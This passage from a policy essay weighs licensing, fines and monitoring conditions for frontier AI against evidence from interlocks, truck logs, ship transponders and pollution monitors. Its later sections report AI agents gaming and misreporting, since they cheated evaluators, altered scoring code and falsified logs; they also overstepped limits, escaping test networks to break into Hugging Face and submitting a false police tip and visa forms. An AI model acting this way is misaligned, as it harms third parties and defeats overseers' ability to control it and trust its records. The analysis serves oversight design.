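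Congress had exempted most export-control decisions from the notice rule in section 558(c) and from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, according to govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Commerce also had not technically suspended a licence, because Anthropic had never needed one to offer its models. It had created a new requirement that the company could not meet in time, which had the same practical effect as a suspension. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer applied only to one section of that order.

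The Constitution still applied, and the government's process compares poorly with the one in *Barchi*. Barchi had 16 days' notice, a specific accusation and a test result to challenge, while Anthropic had 90 minutes and a letter without reasons. An official who honestly believes that criminals are about to obtain a cyber weapon should not have to wait 16 days, so the speed was a lesser failing than the lack of a neutral person to examine Amazon's report soon afterwards. That person could have tried the technique on other models within a day or two, and could have found out whether Anthropic had really refused to act. Instead, the company spent 18 days negotiating with the department that had issued the order, longer than the suspension in *Barchi* was meant to last.

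Customers had even less opportunity to object. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose developers included Canadians working in Canada, sued on 23 June and called the harm to its business "existential". The order was meant to improve safety, but according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), it also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while the institute was evaluating the models. A licensing statute could prevent this by exempting official evaluators from any suspension.

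On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. Rozenshtein likewise called on Congress to provide standards and a defined procedure. Ordinary licensing law already provides most of what they wanted: written reasons, a prompt hearing and published conditions for getting the licence back.

### Fines and the value of a licence

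Even a perfectly fair fine achieves little if the company would rather pay it than comply. Lieu's bill allows up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for coverage, earns about $1.4 million a day, so one day's fine would cost it more than two weeks' revenue. The effect shrinks quickly as companies grow:

| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | $20 million fine as a share of daily revenue |
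|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 1,460% |
| $5 billion | $13.7 million | 146% |
| $20 billion | $54.8 million | 37% |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 15% |
| $400 billion | $1.1 billion | 1.8% |

OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $20 billion by the end of 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of just over $400 billion that year, mostly from advertising. The largest fine in the bill would equal about 26 minutes of Alphabet's revenue each day.

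A company that obeys a shutdown order loses revenue but saves the cost of running the model. Suppose that half of a model's revenue goes on computing and other costs that end when it stops. If the model brings in $20 billion a year, obeying costs the developer about $27 million a day, while disobeying costs $20 million a day in fines. Under this assumption, paying the fine is cheaper whenever annual revenue exceeds $14.6 billion. Lawsuits and public anger would change the calculation, but the statute should not depend on them. Anthropic faced more than fines under export law, because wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

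A fine set as a share of revenue grows with the company. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, 3% of annual worldwide turnover, equals about 11 days' revenue for any large company. But a one-off fine of this kind can still be worth paying if the alternative is closing a profitable service for months.

Losing the right to operate costs a company more when its product earns more, and the losses continue until the company complies. An 18-day suspension removes about 5% of a product's annual revenue, which is more than the maximum European fine if the company sells nothing else. Anthropic lost less than that because it could still sell its other models. Suspension nearly put Cruise out of business because it had no other source of revenue.

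The regulator may not dare to suspend a licence. If hospitals and banks depend on a model, its developer can reasonably bet that officials will tolerate late reports and missing logs for a long time. The regulator needs lesser penalties that it could realistically impose, such as a ban on taking new customers or on releasing the next model. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so a delayed release would hurt them competitively without interrupting service to existing customers. Suspension would then be necessary mainly when the model already in use was dangerous, or when the developer ignored the lesser penalties.

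## What monitoring conditions have achieved

A regulator that suspends a licence over missing logs is assuming that the logs make the product safer. In other industries, monitoring usually changes the behaviour it measures, at least while the monitoring continues and someone acts on the results, but researchers have found it much harder to show that it prevents crashes or deaths. There is almost no public evidence yet on its effects in frontier AI.

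### Alcohol interlocks

Courts and licensing agencies often offer convicted drunk drivers an ignition interlock as an alternative to a suspended licence. The device stops the car from starting if a breath test puts the driver's blood alcohol above a low limit, such as 0.025%.

*Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* describes two meta-analyses, both of which found that offenders were about 64% less likely to reoffend while they had an interlock. Offenders who accept an interlock may be more careful to begin with, which would exaggerate its effect. A randomised trial in Maryland, which Kenneth Beck and colleagues published in 1999, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,387 repeat offenders to either an interlock programme or the usual treatment. The interlock group's risk of another alcohol-related traffic offence during the year was also about 64%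 lower.

All but one of the evaluations found that the benefit disappears when the device comes out of the car. An older review, *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers*, reported that the risk returned to the level of offenders who had never had an interlock. Interlocks seem to stop people from driving drunk without changing their habits. This would matter less for an AI developer, since a licence condition lasts as long as the licence. But it suggests that a regulator should not relax its monitoring just because a developer has had a few good years.

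Interlock records also help to identify which drivers need monitoring for longer, because those whom the device often prevented from starting their cars were more likely to reoffend after its removal. An AI regulator could similarly send evaluators more often to a developer whose safeguards kept failing.

Most offenders avoid installing an interlock. Only 10% to 20% choose it over a short suspension, and the estimated installation rate in 2013 was 20%. If 20% of offenders have an interlock and it cuts their offences by 64%, offences by the whole group fall by only about 13%, assuming that those who install it are as risky as the rest. More offenders accept the device when the alternative is worse, such as house arrest with electronic monitoring. As with breath tests, compliance depends heavily on the consequences of refusing.

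#### Fatal crashes

Two studies in the review *Motor Vehicle Safety* compared US states with different interlock laws. Kaufman and colleagues used federal data from 2004 to 2013 and found that requiring interlocks for all convicted drunk drivers was associated with 15% fewer alcohol-related deaths. That was 0.8 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.5, so the true effect could be very small. Teoh and colleagues covered 2001 to 2019 and found that states requiring interlocks for everyone convicted had 26% fewer drivers above the legal alcohol limit in fatal crashes than states without an interlock law. States that required them only for repeat offenders had 9% fewer.

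The devices alone are unlikely to explain the 26% figure. Fewer than a tenth of drunk drivers in fatal crashes have a recent drunk-driving conviction, so even a perfect interlock in every convicted driver's car would prevent only a small share of these crashes. The laws may also deter people who have never been convicted, and states that pass them may be stricter about drunk driving in other ways. The studies provide some evidence that interlock laws save lives, but it is much weaker than the Maryland trial's evidence on reoffending.

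South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme combined frequent monitoring with small penalties that were almost certain to follow a violation. Participants, many of them repeat drunk drivers, took breath tests twice a day or wore a bracelet that detected alcohol, and those who failed or missed a test usually went to jail for a day or two. *Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring With Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations* (Kilmer, Nicosia and colleagues, 2013) compared counties that adopted the programme at different times. At the county level, repeat drunk-driving arrests fell by 12% and domestic violence arrests by 9%, while the evidence on crashes was mixed. A regulator that threatens only to close down a developer's whole service relies instead on a severe penalty that may not be imposed.

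### Electronic logs in trucks

The US rule requiring electronic logs in most interstate trucks took effect in December 2017, after a court challenge by truckers failed. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by keeping tired drivers off the road.

The best study of the rule is *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021), which used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. It compared small carriers, which had mostly waited until the law forced them to buy the devices, with a control group of eight large carriers. Like many large carriers, these eight had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them.

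After monitoring devices became mandatory in US trucks, violations of the limits on drivers' hours fell by 43% at carriers with a single truck, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Enforcement seems to have mattered, as officials concentrated on educating drivers until 1 April 2018. The researchers' article in EHS Today, *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019), reports that the worst violations fell by roughly 36% soon after the rule began and by more than 50% once officials enforced it strictly.

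But violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26% at the single-truck carriers. Crashes among small carriers did not fall, and Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD mandate FMCSA and the law of unintended consequences* reported that they rose relative to those of large carriers. Scott and colleagues suggest that drivers who could no longer stretch their hours drove faster to cover the same distance and earn the same pay. They called this offence displacement, in which people break fewer of the rules that the device monitors and more of those it does not. Speeding is more strongly linked to fatal crashes than fatigue is, so drivers may have replaced one offence with a more dangerous one.

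The study covered less than nine months under the rule and only five months of strict enforcement, so it could have missed a slower improvement. But Elking (2022) compared road deaths before and after the rule and also found no reduction.

An earlier government study was far more encouraging. Trucks with electronic logs had an 11.7% lower crash rate and a 53% lower rate of driving-hours violations, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. But the study covered 11 carriers, mostly larger ones, that had chosen to install the devices, so safer companies may have bought them first. The data on preventable crashes support this explanation. A device that kept tired drivers off the road should reduce preventable crashes most, but their rate was only 5.1% lower.

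This difference between volunteers and companies under a mandate matters for frontier AI because most evidence that evaluation access works comes from developers that agreed to it, and they may be the ones that would have fixed their faults anyway. Displacement is also a plausible risk. If a regulator judged developers by how often agents exceeded their permissions, a developer could improve its figures by giving agents broader permissions, even though the agents could then do more damage.

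#### Devices that falsified the record

Manufacturers of electronic logging devices (ELDs) for trucks certify that their own products meet the federal standard. On 12 November 2026, almost nine years after the rule took effect, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) removed 133 devices from its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once. It revoked 121, and the providers withdrew the other 12 (Lockridge, 2026, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*). The agency alleged that some providers let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time and invent rest breaks while the truck was moving, and that others uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed so little driving time that trucks appeared to have travelled at up to 130 miles an hour.

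These allegations also cast some doubt on the 43% fall in hours violations. Inspectors find many violations by reading the logs, so a driver who pays someone to edit the record appears to obey the limit. Paper logs were easy to falsify too, so the figures could overstate or understate the true change in driving hours.

FMCSA revoked 38 electronic logging devices (ELDs) in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024 (FreightWaves, *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown*). Removing the people and software behind them is harder. *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026) described research suggesting that dozens of registered devices may run on the same software, so a fault can survive under another brand after the agency revokes one product. In May 2026, FMCSA revoked two devices that shared an address and owner with a third, Phoenix ELD. Court documents had linked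 Phoenix to an alleged cheating scheme at a 200-truck company, where drivers swore that an editing service routinely gave them extra hours (CCJ, *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry*, 2026).

FMCSA has tightened its checks since December 2025 by comparing each new application with its lists of active and revoked devices, CDLLife reported. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade body, wants outside organisations, rather than manufacturers, to certify devices.

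Evidence of tampering with electronic logging devices (ELDs) may help inspectors find dangerous companies. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) describes a study by the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspectors and officials, that used results from its annual inspection campaign. Carriers cited for tampering had a crash rate nearly 56% higher, according to *CVSA study links ELD tampering to nearly 56% higher crash rate* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). This is only a correlation, since a company that neglects its brakes may also be willing to falsify its logs, but inspectors can use it to decide whom to visit next without knowing the cause.

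For the same reason, an AI licence should not rely on logging software that only its manufacturer has certified. Even a tamper-evident log would not have exposed a device that recorded the wrong hours from the start, so someone other than the manufacturer has to test whether the records are accurate.

### Ships that switch off their transponders

Many fishing vessels carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts the ship's identity and position. Engineers designed it to prevent collisions, but satellites can pick up the signals, so researchers and coastal states also use it to look for illegal fishing, although the crew can turn it off.

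Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, measured how often fishing crews disabled their Automatic Identification System (AIS) transmitters. They searched more than 3.7 billion AIS messages from 2017 to 2019 for gaps in transmission more than 50 nautical miles from shore. Crowded waters and poor equipment can also interrupt the signal, as Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018) explained in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems*, so Welch and colleagues used a set of rules to identify the gaps most likely to be deliberate.

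The researchers found 55,368 suspected cases. More than 40% of the vessels in these waters had at least one, and the gaps hid between 3.2% and 6% of fishing activity, depending on how the longest gaps were counted. The figure was as high as 21% for tuna purse seiners, which surround a school of fish with a net.

Where the gaps occurred suggests several motives:

- Illegal fishing: gaps were common at the edge of other countries' waters. One ship, the *Oyang 77*, turned off its transponder nine times near Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it fishing there illegally.
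- Unrecorded transfers of catch: gaps were also common where refrigerated cargo ships loitered, which may mean that crews were moving fish between ships out of sight.
- Competition: trawlers often went silent in rich fishing grounds, probably to keep rivals away.
- Piracy: tuna boats hid their positions in dangerous waters near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea.

AIS is a poor model for a licence condition in one respect, because not every vessel has to carry it or leave it on. Many of these gaps were therefore legal. American trawlers that went silent on AIS off Alaska still had a separate government tracker, which they could not legally turn off. Competitors could not receive its signals, so crews could hide from them while the regulator still tracked the vessel. A confidential feed from an AI developer to the regulator would work in the same way, and would remove one legitimate reason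 for switching it off, which is to keep information from competitors.

Welch and colleagues show how often people interrupt a monitor when they have a reason to and face little penalty, and that the interruptions are informative. In one case, a crew turned off the ship's transponder, but another attached to the fishing gear kept broadcasting and revealed a transfer of catch. The study did not measure whether tracking reduces illegal fishing.

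When an emissions monitor at an American power plant stops working for long, the plant must fill in the missing hours with high readings, and the assumed figures rise as more data go missing. This rule penalises gaps in the record, and a logging condition for AI could do the same. If a developer lost a day's records of safeguard failures, the regulator could assume that day was as bad as the worst day of the past year, unless the developer had another way of showing what happened.

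### Pollution monitors

Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors for fine particles run only one day in six, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite measurements of haze to compare the air near these monitors on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the gap was larger when an area was at risk of breaching the federal standard. Local officials also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that they helped coordinate the temporary reductions.

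An average difference of 1.6% is small, and most polluters evidently did not adjust. But the study is useful because Zou had an independent measurement, which showed that the air was slightly dirtier than the official monitors indicated. Volkswagen's cars also polluted less when tested, and the difference was much larger. Announced evaluations of an AI model have the same weakness, which a regulator could reduce cheaply by choosing the test days at random and keeping them secret.

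Continuous monitors close that gap, but they don't necessarily cut pollution by themselves. In Surat, an industrial city in the Indian state of Gujarat, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 317 plants (*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, 2025). The plants, which mostly served the textile industry, had all installed devices that continuously measured the particles leaving their chimneys. The researchers randomly assigned 162 of them to a new emissions market. The other 155 stayed under the old rules, which limited the concentration of particles and included occasional inspections.

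The market worked as follows:

1. The regulator set a cap on the total particulate emissions of the plants in the market.
2. Each plant needed permits to cover its measured emissions and could trade them with other plants.
3. A plant that emitted more than its permits allowed lost money from a deposit it had already paid.

Plants in the market held permits for 99% of their emissions, and they emitted 20% to 30% less than plants under the old rules. Both groups had continuous monitors, so the monitors cannot explain the difference. Plants in the market, unlike the others, paid for each extra kilogram they emitted.

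The experiment shows that the regulator had missed a large and fairly cheap reduction in pollution while it collected continuous data and kept enforcing in the old way. The earlier experiment with auditors in Gujarat is consistent with this, since better information reduced pollution there once the regulator could trust the reports. The monitors may have had some effect before the market began, but the experiment does not measure it, because no group of plants went without them.

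Operators also have more reason to falsify a reading when money depends on it. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) compared readings from chimney monitors at Chinese coal plants with satellite data after the government tightened its sulphur dioxide limits. The satellite data broadly matched the reported reductions at plants facing moderate limits, but not at those facing the strictest. A regulator that starts penalising developers for what their logs contain should therefore increase its independent checks at the same time.

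### The record of AI developers

California's SB 53 is the first American law under which reports on frontier models have had time to accumulate. Nearly a year after it took effect, nobody outside the government knows how many have been filed. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027, according to ZwillGen, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Individual incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

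Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. According to Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, these are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. There are no public figures on how many summaries have arrived on time.

The first annual summary will be difficult to interpret. A count of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers missed what happened, or that they decided it did not qualify. The definition of a reportable incident makes the last possibility quite likely. As National Law Review explains, theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. The deception must materially increase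 catastrophic risk and happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

#### Whether the OpenAI incident was reportable

The agents that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises an account by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established. According to the panel, between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs meant to stay separate. They cheated an automated evaluator and tried to hide it, altered the program that scored them, and falsified their activity logs. After OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had used and wiped their message board, the agents built another board within days of the tests resuming.

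No deaths or injuries are known, so only the deception category could have required OpenAI to file a report. OpenAI could argue that the tests were meant to provoke such behaviour, and California could reply that they were not designed to provoke an attack on another company. Whether OpenAI filed a report is not public.

Under the text published by Counsel Stack, the law's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, as does its 24-hour deadline for alerting a suitable authority, such as the police, if someone's life is in imminent danger. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. If "discovery" means the audit, the deadlines did not start running until about two months after the engineers first saw the traffic. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because the company needed someone to investigate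 the traffic in May.

Anthropic's search of its own evaluation transcripts is the best example so far of stored logs proving useful. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The company already had the transcripts but found the cases only when it had a reason to look. There was only about one case per 35,000 transcripts, so a regulator that read a small random sample would almost certainly have missed them.

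These two cases support a duty to keep logs and a separate duty to search them. They also suggest that an agent should not be able to edit the system that records its actions. They don't show whether legal duties would have led to either search sooner, because OpenAI's audit and Anthropic's review were apparently the companies' own decisions.

#### Following published safety frameworks

It is hard to measure whether large developers follow their published frameworks, as SB 53 requires, partly because they write the frameworks themselves. The California Assembly's analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A developer with a vague framework has less to violate than one with a precise one.

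The first well-known allegation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI was treating the model as having "high" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sabotage, for any model at that level, and argued that OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI disputed this, calling the wording ambiguous and saying that it intended the requirement for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

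Both readings have some basis, and that ambiguity is itself a problem when the developer wrote the rule. OpenAI's interpretation might be sincere, but it came after the release. A licence could prevent such disputes by having the regulator or an evaluator agree on the meaning of each threshold beforehand.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53 (McGuireWoods, 2025), so The Midas Project could not take the matter to court under that law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. No penalty under the law appears to have become public, for this release or any other. That could mean that developers are complying, that the attorney general is still investigating, or that nobody in government has checked.

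*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough baseline from before these duties were binding. It scored 16 companies on the promises they had made in 2023 and 2024. The average company earned about half of the available points. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%. Because the study could score only what companies had disclosed, some of the low marks may reflect secrecy rather than poor security. Repeating it on the frameworks that SB 53 requires would show whether disclosure has improved, though not whether the models are safer.

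#### Early enforcement in Europe

The European Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a recall or a formal finding against a provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act. Its enforcement powers are only four months old, and older models are still in their transition period, so it is too early to conclude much from this. No public count exists of the serious incidents providers have reported.

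In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, after users had produced sexualised images of real people with its chatbot, Grok. Because the case was not brought under the AI Act, it will not show whether that Act's evaluations and incident reports work.

### Three outcomes to keep apart

Supporters of monitoring can cite an impressive number for almost any of these schemes, but the numbers measure different things. A company can comply with the monitoring rule by installing the device and leaving it on, and with the underlying safety rule by driving within the hours limit or staying below the emissions cap. Neither kind of compliance guarantees the third outcome, a fall in the number of people hurt.

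| Scheme | Complied with the monitoring rule? | Complied with the safety rule? | Less harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol interlocks | Poorly, since most offenders never install one | Yes, but only while the device is in the car | Probably, but the state comparisons are weak |
| Electronic truck logs | Widely, though some devices falsified records | Apparently, for hours of driving | No sign of it |
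| Ships' transponders | Many crews switched them off, often legally | Not measured | Not measured |
| One-day-in-six air monitors | Not measured | Slightly better on monitored days | Not measured |
| Surat's emissions market | Yes | Yes, almost completely | Emissions fell; researchers only modelled the lives saved |
| AI incident reports and frameworks | No public data | One disputed allegation | No data |

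The middle column has the strongest evidence, because randomised trials support both the interlock and the Surat results. Both systems responded automatically to a bad reading, by stopping the car from starting or by requiring the plant to get another permit. An AI company that only sends its logs to an understaffed office is more like the Surat plants that stayed under the old rules.

The truck logs are the clearest reason not to treat the middle column as proof of safety. A legislature could require AI developers to report safeguard failures, see the failures decline for three years, and still not know whether a catastrophe had become less likely. Catastrophes are so rare, and frontier developers so few, that no trial could directly detect a change in the risk.

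A regulator could still measure something closer to harm than compliance is. Before the licence conditions took effect, it could have evaluators run a secret set of attacks on every covered model and record how many succeeded. Repeating this each year with new attacks of similar difficulty would show whether the safeguards had improved, without relying on the developers' logs. The regulator could also introduce some conditions for different developers at different times, in random order, as researchers did with the Gujarat reforms across hundreds of plants. With five or six developers, the results would be rough but better than the evidence available now.

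## Applying the conditions to companies that run AI agents

A regulator can know five or six frontier developers individually, but not the operators that run agents on their models. OpenAI alone reported more than a million business customers in November 2025. Many of them only use a chatbot, but any of them could start running agents without permission. Operators are often small and have no safety staff. Most did not train the model and cannot inspect its weights, so they are unlikely to be able to explain why an agent misbehaved.

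Operators control what the agent can reach. They choose its task, give it passwords and a payment card, and decide which actions need a person's approval. The host, whose servers run the model, may be the developer or a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Legislators would have to divide the monitoring conditions among the developer, host and operator according to what each can see and stop.

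### A retailer with purchasing agents

Suppose a furniture retailer with 40 employees orders stock using agents that run on a frontier model hosted by its developer. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, an agent looking for cheaper chairs finds a supplier's staff password on a public web page. It logs in to the supplier's ordering system and starts buying at the staff price. Nobody at the retailer returns to work until 9 a.m. on Monday.

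The developer's servers receive the agent's instructions, the model's answers and each request to use a tool, so its logs would contain the decision to use the password. But the developer would not know whether the supplier had allowed this or whether the orders went through. The retailer's systems hold the orders, the payments and the name of the employee who set up the agent. An investigator would need both sets of records and a shared reference number to match them.

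The developer could suspend the retailer's account within seconds of noticing. That would stop the agent from making new decisions, but it would not cancel any orders. The retailer could cancel them, revoke the agent's passwords and freeze its card. If the agent spends $400 every ten minutes, it will have placed 378 orders worth $151,200 by Monday morning. A bank limit of $2,000 a day would keep the total to $8,000 over the four calendar days from Friday to Monday, even if nobody noticed. For a small operator, a spending limit is a better safeguard than an off switch that someone has to press.

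The retailer would probably be the first party held liable for the loss. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, software can form a binding contract for the company using it even if no employee reviews the terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answers. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it acted autonomously. The law does not specify how a developer and an operator share the loss, and developers' standard contracts usually cap what they owe business customers.

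A licence breach is separate from a lawsuit, and each company should answer for the duties it can perform. The developer should risk its licence if it loses the record of tool requests or ignores its own alerts. The retailer should answer for giving an agent a payment card with no spending limit, or for having no one the developer can call on a Saturday.

### The same agents on downloaded weights

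If the retailer instead runs downloaded weights on its own machines, no developer can step in. The retailer can log everything the model does, but it can also delete the log or never create one. If it rents the machines from a cloud company, that company can switch them off. But cloud companies do not ordinarily inspect what their customers run, so the company would learn of a problem only from a complaint or an order.

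| Task | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Log prompts, answers and tool requests | Developer or operator | Operator only |
| Log orders and payments | Operator | Operator |
| Stop the model | Developer or operator | Operator, or the cloud company if the machines are rented |
| Stop the spending | Operator or its bank | Operator or its bank |
| Fix a flaw in the model | Developer, for every customer at once | Each operator, for its own copy |

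Outside evaluators can test published weights without anyone's permission. But an operator may have retrained its copy, and a flaw that evaluators find stays in each copy until its operator replaces that copy.

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is a reason for legislatures to be cautious about pushing every operator towards hosted models. When its staff tried to analyse the intrusion with hosted frontier models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company's systems.

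### The agents that reached Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its own models were behind the intrusion. They were taking a test of hacking ability, with the safeguards for customers switched off, and broke into Hugging Face looking for a way to cheat. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's technical report the following month gave the dates:

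| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
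| 8 July | Agents reached the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion |

OpenAI recognised its part in the intrusion nine days after the first break-in and eight weeks after the first sighting in May. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion by itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible.

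A duty to keep logs would have changed little, because OpenAI already had the records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff failed to act on several warning signs. A duty to search the logs might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had been monitoring its models' chains of thought, the text in which they reason through a task, but mainly for internal coding and less for research. It has since extended this monitoring and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though OpenAI designed the system knowing what had happened.

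The records may not have been fully reliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders see. It is unclear whether the two reports describe the same records. Either way, METR's finding strengthens the case for keeping records where agents cannot alter them.

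Outside evaluators got access only after the incident, too late to prevent it. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's handling of this one. A regulator would most want to know about that handling, so a licence should let investigators examine it.

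METR wants much broader access in future, including the ability to run the models involved and study their training data. It had already documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

An evaluator who reviewed the test beforehand might have noticed one cause. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A deployment licence would have required such a review only if the licence covered internal use.

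*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the incident as an example when they introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A shutdown duty would have helped less than one might expect, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June and chose not to. They did take the compromised service offline in early July, but agents reached the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI needed rules for when to stop a test and what it had to understand before restarting.

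A tested shutdown procedure could have limited the later damage to OpenAI itself. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems during the roughly five and a half hours between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything using that family of models, then found another copy still running and stopped it on 29 July. A drill might have shown that OpenAI could not quickly find every copy. In August the company was still building tools to halt tests across the whole organisation. Under its new policy, staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

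### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour, in which Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms and obtained restricted data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

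The best-documented case began on 18 July. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips, and the model submitted an invented account of having seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

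Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable, although the tip had gone to spam and no detective had received it.

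*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reported that agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department in May and August. At least four months therefore passed between the first applications and Anthropic's public account.

As at OpenAI, the logs existed, so a duty to keep them would have added nothing. Reviewing the logs promptly could have cut the delay to days, but it would not have stopped the tip. A kill switch would not have stopped it either, because the model had finished before anyone knew what it was doing. Requiring a person to approve any form sent to a public authority would have prevented the tip, as would testing on copies of websites. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

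Automatic blocking works only on problems that someone has anticipated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a monitor, deployed by the end of August, that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person. It looks for agents that try to escape a test or unexpectedly get internet access. The model that wrote to the police was meant to have internet access, so this monitor would probably have let the tip through.

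One of Anthropic's earlier cases provides better evidence for evaluation access. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system, and the company's first search of its transcripts missed it. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The prospect of an outside reader had made the company look again. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's agreement with Anthropic also lets employees share confidential information, and initially runs for eight weeks.

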